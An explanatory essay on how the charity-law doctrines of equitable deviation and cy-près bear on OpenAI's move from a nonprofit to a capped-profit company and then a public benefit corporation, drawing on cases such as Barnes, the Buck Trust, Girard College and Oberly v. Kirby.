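# Equitable deviation, cy-près and the restructuring of OpenAI

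## OpenAI as a charity and its changing structure

Equitable deviation and cy-près are doctrines of charity law that let a court alter the terms of a charitable gift. Equitable deviation lets a court change how trustees carry out a charitable trust when unforeseen circumstances hinder its purpose. For example, a court might let a school sell a campus that floods every spring and rebuild on higher ground. Cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning roughly "as near as possible", lets a court replace a charitable purpose that has failed with one reasonably close to it. A court would need cy-près to redirect a fund for treating a disease that no longer exists so that it treats a current disease. Courts change purposes far less readily than means, so it can matter a good deal which one a proposed change affects.

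OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity moved most of its work into a for-profit company it controlled, and in October 2025 it turned that company into a more conventional corporation with ordinary stock. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. Critics argue that OpenAI has abandoned the purpose it was founded for, while OpenAI says that only its structure has changed.

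### Settlors, trustees, directors and the public

A settlor creates a charitable trust by handing property to trustees and setting the terms on which they must hold it. The trustees hold legal title, but they may use the property only for the charitable purpose the settlor chose, which must be a public end such as education, the relief of poverty or scientific research. The terms usually also include instructions about method, which lawyers call administrative terms, such as where the charity should operate, how it should invest and how many trustees it should have. Unlike a private trust, which benefits particular people such as the settlor's children, a charitable trust benefits the public or some indefinite part of it.

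A charitable corporation achieves a similar result through a different legal structure. Its founders file a certificate of incorporation with a state, creating a legal person that owns its property outright. A board of directors runs the corporation and owes it two main duties: care, which means making informed decisions, and loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of the directors' own. The corporation has no settlor in the strict sense. The incorporator signs the certificate and donors supply the money, though a donor who makes a restricted gift (one that the charity may use only for a purpose the donor specified) comes fairly close to being a settlor. It is disputed whether courts should treat the corporation itself as something like a trustee, and much of the argument over OpenAI depends on the answer.

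Both kinds of charity have the same problem with enforcement. Stockholders can sue if directors misuse an ordinary company's assets, and beneficiaries can sue if a trustee misuses those of a private trust. But nobody owns a charity, and a member of the public with no greater interest in it than anyone else normally cannot sue. American law gives the job to the state attorney general, who represents the charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

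The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI, Delaware's because OpenAI incorporated there and California's because it operates and holds charitable assets there. OpenAI has therefore had to satisfy both elected officials at once. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's terms for not objecting to the latest restructuring. It cites a state statute that gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of charitable corporations, including corporations from other states.

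### 2015: a corporation without owners

Jonathan Levy, the incorporator, filed OpenAI, Inc.'s certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. The charity received its first assets in January 2016 and its federal tax exemption that November. It then registered with California's attorney general, attaching the certificate and its bylaws to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

The nonprofit had no stock and so no stockholders. Its certificate also ruled out members, who elect the board in some nonprofits, although its bylaws gave that title to the serving directors. In practice this made the board self-perpetuating. The directors, who could number from one to seven, elected the board each year, filled vacancies and could remove one another. They also had the right to vote on a sale of substantially all the assets and on any amendment to the certificate, which on its face would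 include changes to the article that states the purpose. The 2017 form listed three directors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also president.

Under the certificate, the nonprofit's property is irrevocably dedicated to its purposes (broadly, AI research and technology for the public benefit), and no part of its income or assets may go to the private benefit of a director, officer or anyone else. It may pay reasonable salaries but not dividends. If it dissolved, whatever remained after its debts were paid would have to go to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for a public purpose.

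The directors' duty was simple because they had no investors to consider. The California Attorney General and OpenAI later agreed that, under Delaware law, the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties (duties to act for someone else's benefit) to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The nonprofit's directors have owed these duties throughout, but the business beneath the nonprofit has changed, as have the duties of the people who run that business.

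### 2019: the capped-profit company

By 2018 the board had come to think that donations would never pay for the computing power that advanced AI research required, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. As an illustration, the letter compares two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-1, from 2018, and GPT-3, from 2020, which took more than 17,000 times the computing power. Rivals with no charitable commitments were meanwhile spending billions. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions too, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. It created a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP.

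OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the returns without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. (A limited liability company, still under the nonprofit, later replaced the partnership.) The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the partnership. In exchange, according to OpenAI's lawyers, it received a capped equity stake equal to the fair market value of those assets, based on an independent valuation that the board had sought. It also received the residual, which was everything left over once all the other parties had reached their caps.

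For the first round of investors, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance rather than applying a general rule, and it expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those reports were right, each cap would have doubled in a little under four years, and the longer profits took to arrive, the more investors could have received before the nonprofit was entitled to the remainder.

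The nonprofit's board kept control and governed the partnership directly. As safeguards, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors.

OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

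OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows how far the work had moved from the nonprofit to the partnership. The partnership had employed around 100 people in March 2019. The nonprofit reported 11 employees for 2020, about $21 million in net assets and eight voting directors, four of whom it counted as independent. It still listed GPT-3 among its own accomplishments, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P.", and so presented the partnership as an instrument of the charity.

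The board used its power most dramatically in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive and director. He returned after what OpenAI's lawyers describe as a wave of support that included virtually all employees. The episode suggested that the board's authority was hard to use against employees who could leave and who held stakes in the business, though it showed no gap in the board's legal authority.

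### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors disliked the profit caps. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many investors it approached in its later funding rounds declined because it could not offer a traditional and easily understood equity interest, and that the money it did secure was conditional on a change of structure in the near term. One such condition, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, was that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business without caps on profits.

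On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' interests. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, quotes the plan's central sentence: the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have survived as a grant-making charity with a minority shareholding. Press reports in January 2025 valued the proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated to be between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation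 used.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, when news of the intended change first came out, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act. That month, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged both attorneys general to intervene, arguing that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public.

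On May 5, 2025, the board reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice gives the attorneys general a larger role, describing "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In both accounts, the directors reached the final structure with outside input, which bears on whether it reflects their own judgment of what the mission required.

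The reversal changed only the plan for control. The for-profit would still become a PBC, and the profit caps would still be removed. Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". In September OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake in the new corporation would exceed $100 billion.

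### 2025: the public benefit corporation

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, the day after the date of the California memorandum and the same day that Delaware announced its Statement of No Objection. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the nonprofit's board, announced that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a business with stockholders. California law uses "public benefit corporation" for a kind of nonprofit, and the memorandum's opening recitals use the phrase in both senses, once for OpenAI's new for-profit company and once for charities that the attorney general supervises.

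Every owner now holds ordinary stock, which rises and falls in value with the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets, but OpenAI has not published how many. At the closing valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would mean a company worth about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares issued.

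The Foundation is now very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes figures from the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. The charity began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. These figures are not enough to judge whether the exchange was a good one, because the old residual right also had value, possibly a great deal.

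Whether the trade benefits the charity depends on how *D*, the total OpenAI ever distributes to its owners, compares with *C*, the sum of all the capped claims. Under the 2019 terms, the residual paid the nonprofit nothing until *D* passed *C*, and then it paid *D* − *C*. A 26 percent holding pays 0.26*D* from the first dollar. The two are equal when *D* − *C* = 0.26*D*, or when *D* is about 1.35 times *C*. Below that point, ordinary stock is worth more to the charity. Far above it, the residual would have captured nearly all of each additional dollar, compared with about a quarter for the stock. This calculation leaves out the warrant, future dilution and the nonprofit's own capped stake, which press reports in 2023 put at about 2 percent of the equity. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate *C*. Not For Private Gain concluded for this reason that a full assessment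 was impossible.

The OpenAI Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of share, Class N common stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. This stock is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar, members of a coalition critical of the restructuring, point out that the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board. The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N stock, though it would have to notify California's attorney general before a change of control.

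Only the Foundation can appoint PBC directors, through its Class N share, but Not For Private Gain notes that stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. That threshold would fall if the Foundation sold its stock or if new share issues diluted it. The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore help to protect the directors it appoints through the Class N share.

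OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls the business. Not For Private Gain calls the new arrangement a significant downgrade from the "management-level" control of the earlier structure. Both descriptions are defensible. The nonprofit's board could previously decide any question about the company, whereas it now chooses the people who decide and holds a veto over certain fundamental changes and over safety matters.

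The two boards also have largely the same members. At closing, every Foundation director sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter was still the only exception, and OpenAI had added two new directors to both boards. Most Foundation directors who think the company is straying from its mission must therefore vote on whether to replace themselves and their colleagues on the PBC's board.

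Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation manage it for the benefit of its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to OpenAI's lawyers' summary of the statute, must balance three things: the public benefit named in the certificate (here, OpenAI's mission), the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the interests of stockholders. The statute does not rank them. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board could therefore meet this standard whether it usually favored revenue or the mission.

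Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a PBC's directors, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but members of the public have no claim against a PBC director. The attorneys general can oversee the company only through the promises OpenAI made to them in 2025 and through the Foundation, whose directors still owe their duty to the public.

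These are default rules, and a certificate of incorporation can modify them. Under the old company's operating agreement, the mission came first in everything. Shortly after the May announcement, *Not For Private Gain* warned that this priority would disappear unless OpenAI wrote it into the PBC's certificate. OpenAI did so in part. One of the 2025 conditions requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but they balance it against other interests on all other matters, including pricing, products, lobbying and hiring.

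OpenAI's charitable purpose is formally unchanged, and the PBC has adopted the nonprofit's mission as its own. But in 2019 the charity began to pursue its mission through a business and to share the proceeds with private investors up to a limit. In 2025 it gave up the limit, its direct management of the business, and the rule that the mission outranks profit in every decision. The question is which of these changes altered only the means by which OpenAI pursues its purpose, and which, if any, altered the purpose itself.

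## How courts tell a change of means from a change of purpose

Trustees who want to depart from a founder's instructions normally have to ask a court. For equitable deviation, they must show that circumstances the founder did not anticipate have made a method a problem. For cy-près, they must show that the purpose itself has failed. Trustees therefore have a reason to describe whatever they want to change as a method, and their opponents to describe it as part of the purpose.

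American courts draw their tests largely from the Restatements of Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatements, which summarize the law and often influence it. The Second dates from 1959 and the Third from 2003. The Uniform Trust Code, from 2000, is a model statute that each state can enact, alter or ignore. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) listed 21 jurisdictions that had adopted it, and neither Delaware nor California was among them.

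| Text | What a court may change | What must be true first | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equitable deviation** | | | |
| Second Restatement, § 381 | A term of a charitable trust | Compliance is impossible or illegal, or would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes because of circumstances the settlor did not know of or anticipate | Let the trustee depart from the term |
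| Third Restatement, § 66 | An administrative or distributive provision | The settlor did not anticipate the circumstances | Make a change that furthers the trust's purposes |
| Uniform Trust Code, § 412(a) | Administrative or dispositive terms | The settlor did not anticipate the circumstances | Make a change that furthers the trust's purposes, or end the trust, following the settlor's probable intent where practicable |
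| Uniform Trust Code, § 412(b) | Administrative terms | Keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful, or would impair the trust's administration | Modify the terms |
| **Cy-près** | | | |
| Second Restatement, § 399 | A particular charitable purpose | The purpose is impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the settlor also had a more general charitable intention | Apply the property to another purpose within that intention |
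| Third Restatement, § 67 | A particular charitable purpose | The purpose is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful | Apply the property to a purpose that reasonably approximates the original |
| Uniform Trust Code, § 413 | A particular charitable purpose | The purpose is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful | Apply the property consistently with the settlor's charitable purposes |

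### What equitable deviation requires

Courts have traditionally used deviation only for administrative terms. In *Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College* (2016), Simpson, writing for a Pennsylvania appeals court, relied on two definitions of such terms. A standard treatise defines them as details that the settlor prescribed in order to secure something more important, the advantages he wanted the beneficiaries to have. The law professor Martin Begleiter defines them as terms about managing property, such as investing, selling, leasing, paying taxes and appointing successor trustees. He contrasts them with dispositive terms, which identify the beneficiaries and set out what they receive. The Third Restatement calls dispositive terms distributive.

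The older test is hard to meet. Under the Second Restatement, the trustees of the school with the flooded campus must show that staying there would substantially impair the education it offers, and that the founder neither knew about the floods nor expected them. Under the Third, they must show only that moving would further the school's purposes and that the founder had not anticipated the floods. Circumstances need not have changed since the gift, so the land may always have flooded, as long as the founder did not know.

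The Third Restatement and section 412 also extend deviation beyond administrative terms to those that settle who receives what. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 412*, which enacts the code's provision, also allows a court to end a trust on this ground. Any change must still further the trust's purposes. But a charity's purpose is often defined partly by whom it helps, so a court that changes who receives what can come close to changing the purpose.

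Pennsylvania enacted a narrower rule in 2006. A court there may modify only administrative provisions, and only as far as necessary to preserve the trust.

### What cy-près requires

Cy-près can apply to a charitable purpose that is still possible to carry out, although writers often summarize it as a remedy for impossible ones. New York Community Trust (2024) gives the early example of the English chantries, trusts that paid for Catholic masses. When the Reformation made those masses illegal, hundreds of chantries needed new purposes, even though priests could still physically have said the masses. Illegality or impracticability is enough under every version of the test. Newer texts add waste, as in the Utah Code's *75-7-413 Cy pres*, one of the state versions of section 413.

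According to the code's principal drafter, cases of waste normally involve a fund far larger than its purpose needs. The Third Restatement's comments also cover a gift to set up an institution where a similar and effective one already exists, so that a second would serve no useful purpose. A use of money is not wasteful merely because somebody has thought of a better one, according to a Third Restatement comment quoted in *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (Brody 2004).

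Traditionally, trustees had to prove both that a purpose had failed and that the settlor had a general charitable intention, rather than caring only about one particular object. Under the code, a court instead presumes a general intention unless someone rebuts it. The code also drops the requirement that the new purpose be as near as possible to the original. Lopez argues that these changes favor the public interest too heavily over the donor's wishes, and proposes that courts presume a specific intention instead. In Pennsylvania's version, courts must still follow the settlor's intention as nearly as possible, but they may apply cy-près whether that intention was general or specific.

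The two doctrines also overlap. JD Supra describes a trust whose trustee may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities. If that restriction harms the charity, a court can modify it under section 412. But the official comment to section 413 allows courts to use cy-près on administrative terms too. The remedies are hard to tell apart in practice, so the choice of doctrine may hardly matter for a rule about investments. It matters much more when trustees want to change something that the founder may have regarded as the purpose of the gift.

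### Barnes: moving an art collection

Albert C. Barnes, a Philadelphia chemist, made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent it on modern art. In 1922 he created the Barnes Foundation to teach people about art, with his collection displayed in a gallery in suburban Lower Merion. He hung the pictures in ensembles that mixed periods and styles, and ordered that every painting stay where it was when he and his wife died. He also barred his trustees from selling or lending the art, holding social functions at the gallery or amending these terms. Eisenstein notes in *Keeping Charity in Charitable Trust Law* that the Barnes is technically a charitable corporation, though Pennsylvania courts have long treated it as a trust.

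Judges had loosened the Barnes Foundation's terms before. Kelly (1996) recounts in *In Re Barnes Foundation* that the trustees asked in 1991 to sell up to 15 paintings, dropped the idea within months, and in 1992 won permission for a single tour of the art to pay for renovations. By 2002 the trustees expected to lose more than $2 million a year. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Lenfest Foundation offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to central Philadelphia and the board grew from five members to fifteen. The trustees asked a county court to approve both changes, citing deviation and cy-près.

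Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered* describes how Judge Stanley Ott decided the case in two stages. In January 2004 Ott approved the larger board. He found that the size of the board was an administrative matter, that Barnes could not have foreseen the problem, and that the change was necessary to prevent substantial harm to the foundation's purpose. He called the proposed move "far more complex". The trustees had not clearly and convincingly shown that they needed to move, and he wanted proof that moving was the least drastic change that would stabilize the foundation.

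Ott therefore told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling art that was not on display, along with a country estate Barnes had left. Museums generally regard selling art to pay the bills as unethical. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* quotes Ott's view that these ethical problems "may have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes" if the sales would bring in enough. He was looking for any alternative that would leave the gallery where Barnes had put it.

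After six more days of hearings, Ott allowed the move in December 2004. He found that the foundation had clearly and convincingly shown the need to deviate from Barnes's terms, and that its plan was "the least drastic modification necessary to preserve the organization". The trustees would recreate the gallery inside a larger building in Philadelphia, hang the ensembles as Barnes had arranged them, and use the old site for archives and horticulture. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that Ott thought the foundation would otherwise go broke, but doubted that its fundraising targets were realistic.

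Goldman identifies deviation as the doctrine that persuaded the court, and the findings he quotes are about the need to deviate and the least drastic way of doing so. Ott found that teaching art in Lower Merion would bankrupt the foundation, but he did not find that teaching art had failed as a purpose. Art Law Report (2011) and ArtsJournal's *Do You Know the Way to Cy Pres* (2014) both call this a cy-près decision, and ArtsJournal compares it with a ruling that broke up the Corcoran Gallery in Washington. The trustees had pleaded cy-près, which may explain the confusion.

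But Barnes had named Lower Merion in the article of his bylaws that listed the foundation's objects. These were to promote education and the appreciation of the fine arts, "and for this purpose" to maintain a gallery in Lower Merion, with an arboretum. The trustees argued that only the first half stated the purpose. A comment to the Second Restatement allows trustees to rebuild a charity elsewhere even if the founder forbade it, unless keeping it on the original land was "an essential part of the testator's purpose".

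The evidence was mixed. Barnes had chosen the land for its arboretum and had banned new buildings on it after his death. But he never expressly forbade a move, and he wanted his property to go to an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs if his plan became impossible. A court could also read his instruction about the paintings as protecting their positions relative to one another, which a new gallery could reproduce. Goldman concludes that Barnes would have preferred to stay in Lower Merion, other things being equal, but that the foundation's finances meant other things were not equal.

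Ott granted everything the trustees had asked for, including bylaws that replaced "the Township of Lower Merion" with "the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania" in the article on the foundation's purpose. So a court may treat some words in a purpose clause as means and let trustees change them by deviation.

Critics think the court was too lenient. Goldman points out that the 41-page December opinion cited almost no law, and argues that Pennsylvania was in effect applying the Third Restatement's looser test while officially following the Second. He also finds it strange that the need to move arose from the donors' own condition. If the donors had offered the money unconditionally, the trustees probably would not have asked to move, and would almost certainly have lost if they had asked. OpenAI's investors likewise made their funding conditional on a new structure.

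Defenders reply that the mission survived. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* notes that Ott referred to the foundation's educational mission more than a dozen times in his two opinions. But the court has continued to relax the terms. In July 2023, it allowed the trustees to lend works to other institutions and to move pictures temporarily within the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

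### Buck: keeping a fortune in one county

In 1975 Beryl Buck left about $10 million of oil company stock in trust for the benefit of Marin County, just north of San Francisco and one of the richest counties in the United States. Ten years later the stock was worth $400 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, asked to spend some of it elsewhere in the Bay Area. California's attorney general objected that the foundation could still carry out Buck's instructions.

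The case depended on what counted as impracticable. The foundation could not claim that spending the money in Marin was impossible, so it had to persuade the court that confining so much money to such a rich place was impracticable in a wider sense. The court rejected this argument in 1986. Brody reports that it found the trustees could spend all the income "effectively and efficiently in Marin County", and that the geographic restriction was "unequivocal". *The Buck Trust* (1987) quotes a magazine's account that the foundation withdrew because Judge Homer Thompson had prevented it from presenting the heart of its case and it could see that it was going to lose. A new trustee took over distributing the money.

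John Simon, a law professor, thought the court should have applied cy-près on a theory of "posthumous surprise". He argued that Buck would not have restricted her gift in the same way if she had known it was worth $400 million. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and her actual instruction was clear. The newer tests might well not have changed the outcome. The court's finding that the money could do useful work in Marin would strongly counter a claim of waste. Deviation under section 412 would require a change that furthered the trust's purposes, and if the purpose was to help Marin, spending the money in Oakland would not further it.

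Barnes and Buck each restricted their gifts to a place, but a court released only Barnes's trustees from that restriction. The most likely explanation is that Lower Merion was where Barnes's trustees taught, while the people of Marin were the ones Buck's trustees were supposed to help. The Barnes was also running out of money, while the Buck Trust had grown to forty times its founder's bequest. Brody finds that courts are generally least willing to relax geographic limits on who may benefit and most willing to remove racial restrictions. They often, but not always, relax restrictions based on sex or religion.

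### Dartmouth v. Quincy: an unclear line

Ebenezer Woodward, a doctor who died in 1869, left property to the town of Quincy, Massachusetts, to found a school for girls born there, "and none other than these". If the town failed to comply with his will, the property would go to Dartmouth College. A century later the fund's income covered only about $13,000 of the school's $53,000 annual costs, and roughly a quarter to a third of its 100 places were empty. The school proposed to fill the empty places with girls born elsewhere, who would pay full tuition, and Dartmouth sued to stop it.

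Woodward's restriction looks much like Buck's, since both specified whom the gift should help. Massachusetts's highest court nevertheless allowed the proposal. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. City of Quincy*, Cutter (1970) reasoned that Woodward's dominant intention was to provide a good school for Quincy-born girls, and that other girls who paid their own way would help keep it open. He read the restriction as covering only the use of Woodward's own money.

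The figures supported this reading. The school would charge Quincy-born girls $600 and others $800. Woodward's fund contributed $181.41 per student, and the school estimated the wear on its buildings at another $11.11, for a total of $192.52. The extra $200 exceeded that total, so Woodward's gift would not subsidize the outsiders.

Cutter ruled out cy-près in its usual form because the gift had not failed. He relied partly on interpreting the will and partly on the idea that Woodward's detailed methods were subordinate to his charitable purpose. He conceded that it is "not wholly clear in all instances" whether a court is interpreting a trust, allowing a reasonable deviation or applying cy-près. Other courts have been less careful to distinguish the doctrines. Lopez cites a lawyers' committee that found in 1973 that courts often invoked cy-près to make changes when only deviation was at issue.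 Some courts did the opposite and used deviation to replace a purpose because their state did not recognize cy-près.

Cutter also explained why courts should not lightly infer that a founder meant a detailed restriction to be mandatory. The law lets charitable gifts last forever because they benefit the public, and that reason does not necessarily extend to every instruction attached to a gift. Founders should also expect that their institutions will have to adapt.

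### When the means may be part of the purpose

The Girard College case shows the limit of this flexibility. In his 1830 will, Stephen Girard left most of his estate to charity, including funds for a boarding school in Philadelphia for poor orphan boys. In 2013 the school's trustees asked to suspend boarding and the high school grades, and to run a day school for younger children until the endowment recovered. The endowment had fallen from $333 million in 2007 to under $200 million in 2011, and the trustees expected it to run out within 25 years at the current rate of spending. They argued that Girard's purpose was to educate disadvantaged children, and that boarding was only one way of doing so.

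The trial court refused, and Simpson upheld its decision. Girard had written of "maintenance", "residence" and "lodging", and had wanted the boys to stay until they could support themselves, so boarding was part of what he gave them. The appeals court agreed that the trustees had defined his intention too broadly as an "educational institution for children of lesser means". Cy-près also failed, because the school's finances had improved and it could afford to keep boarding for the time being. The trial court left the trustees free to apply again if that changed.

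Whether a change is one of means or purpose depends largely on how broadly a court states the purpose, since a broader purpose turns more of the founder's instructions into means. In the Barnes case the trustees defined the purpose in words Barnes had used for it, while Girard's trustees wrote their own summary, which left out something he had repeatedly asked for. A court will usually start from the founder's language, but it may also have to decide which other documents count. Brody notes that the way a charity solicits a gift can restrict how the gift is used, but also cites a 1961 decision in which a federal court found no such restriction in publicity for the March of Dimes, a campaign against polio. The charity's appeals did not prevent it from changing its methods to serve its objectives better.

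A court can then ask whether the term affects what the beneficiaries receive. Girard's students received a home as well as lessons, so taking away the home would have changed the gift even if the lessons had continued. Expanding a board from five members to fifteen does not directly change anyone's education. This test works less well when a rule about governance or investment protects the beneficiaries' interests, because removing the rule may have large effects that appear only later.

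Courts also consider why the founder chose a method. MacPhail, a Pennsylvania judge, quoted an earlier decision that a court may deviate from a term only if it is not "positively essential to the settlor's scheme". In one case that Goldman cites, a court let an orphans' home move because the donor had mentioned its location only to identify it. But a court can still override a term that the founder explicitly tied to the gift's purpose. Barnes banned social functions because, he said, his gift was "democratic and educational", but Judge Ott allowed fundraising events in 2004.

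An explicit prohibition is not always decisive. Pennsylvania courts have allowed a school to move although its founder expressly forbade it, but have refused to let trustees buy common stocks against a founder's explicit instruction. Courts are also reluctant to let a charity lose its property over a detail. In 1894, in an earlier dispute over Woodward's will, the Massachusetts court held that Quincy had not forfeited the gift by failing to guarantee the 6 percent interest that Woodward required. The guarantee was a way of securing the fund, and Woodward had not made forfeiture the penalty for failing to provide it, as he had for some other conditions.

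Trustees can lose even when a term is clearly administrative, if the founder foresaw the problem. A founder who expected a shortage of money and chose a method anyway has, in effect, already decided how to handle the shortage. Girard knew that his estate's income would rise and fall, and directed the school to take as many students as it could support. Enrollment had ranged from 95 to 1,700. Simpson held that Girard's foresight ruled out deviation under both the Second and the Third Restatements, whether or not boarding was an administrative matter.

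Finally, courts ask whether a smaller change would work, which is why Ott asked about selling art before he would consider moving the gallery. This question matters most under the Second Restatement and Pennsylvania's statute, which require a change to be necessary, and less under the Third Restatement, which requires only that it further the purpose.

All these questions are hard to answer if nobody opposes the trustees. In the Barnes case, the attorney general endorsed the move before the hearings began, and Ott accused the office of abdicating its responsibility to "probe, challenge and question" the plan. In the Girard College case, the attorney general also supported the trustees at trial, but they lost. The office later told the appeals court that the trial judge had to decide independently, whatever position the office had taken.

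## Whether these rules bind a charitable corporation

Stephen Girard and Beryl Buck left their money in trust, whereas OpenAI's founders created a corporation, whose board can normally act without going to court first. Pennsylvania's judges treated the Barnes Foundation as a trust although it was technically a corporation, but courts in some other states, especially Delaware, take the difference more seriously. If only corporate law applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, its board may never have needed equitable deviation or cy-près.

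The dispute involves three easily confused questions: whether a board may amend the charity's purpose, whether it may then spend the charity's existing money on the new purpose, and whether it needs a court's approval. The answers can differ. Suppose the board of an animal shelter decides to run a music school instead. A state could let the board amend the purpose in its certificate but require it to keep spending the existing endowment on animals, so that only new donations paid for music lessons. Or the state could allow both changes, but only with a judge's approval.

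### The corporate view

The best argument for the corporate view is that founders who want a trust can create one. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this argument in a case about a foundation that Fred M. Kirby set up as a corporation in 1931. By 1985 about 80 percent of the foundation's assets were shares in Alleghany, a company that his grandson ran, and the foundation would owe an extra tax unless it disposed of most of them by 1986. It swapped them for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal interest in the other side of the deal.

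Delaware's attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost completely forbids trustees to deal with a trust for their own benefit. He argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations exist for the same purpose, so applying different rules would put form above function. Walsh (1991) answered in *Oberly v. Kirby* that form matters because the founder of a trust binds the money to the terms of a document and the trustees to strict rules, whereas the founder of a corporation chooses the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". Kirby's choice of a corporation deserved the same deference as the intentions of a trust's founder. The court upheld the swap because it was fair to the foundation.

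Walsh gave little weight to wishes that a founding family left out of the certificate. In a 1966 letter, Kirby's son wrote that he hoped later generations would take an interest in managing the foundation. Relatives whom the grandson had pushed off the board relied on this letter, but Walsh called it legally insignificant because the certificate was clear and the family could have amended it. OpenAI's early public statements might carry as little weight in a Delaware court, except where they help to explain an ambiguous phrase in its certificate.

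Delaware's courts also hold that an ordinary donation to a charitable corporation creates no trust. William H. Donner had endowed a Delaware corporation whose members fell out over its grants after he died in 1953. By 1960 they had agreed in principle to divide it, and the directors then gave 55 percent of its assets, about $25 million, to a new foundation with almost identical purposes. Two of Donner's adoptive daughters sued. One appealed, arguing that directors, like trustees, may not give someone else control of a charity's money. Wolcott (1963), in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, assumed that she was right about trustees but found the rule irrelevant. Unless donors attach express conditions, the corporation must use their gifts for its corporate purposes and stay within its powers. Its assets are trust funds only "in a loose sense", and a court finds the terms of that trust in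 the certificate of incorporation and bylaws.

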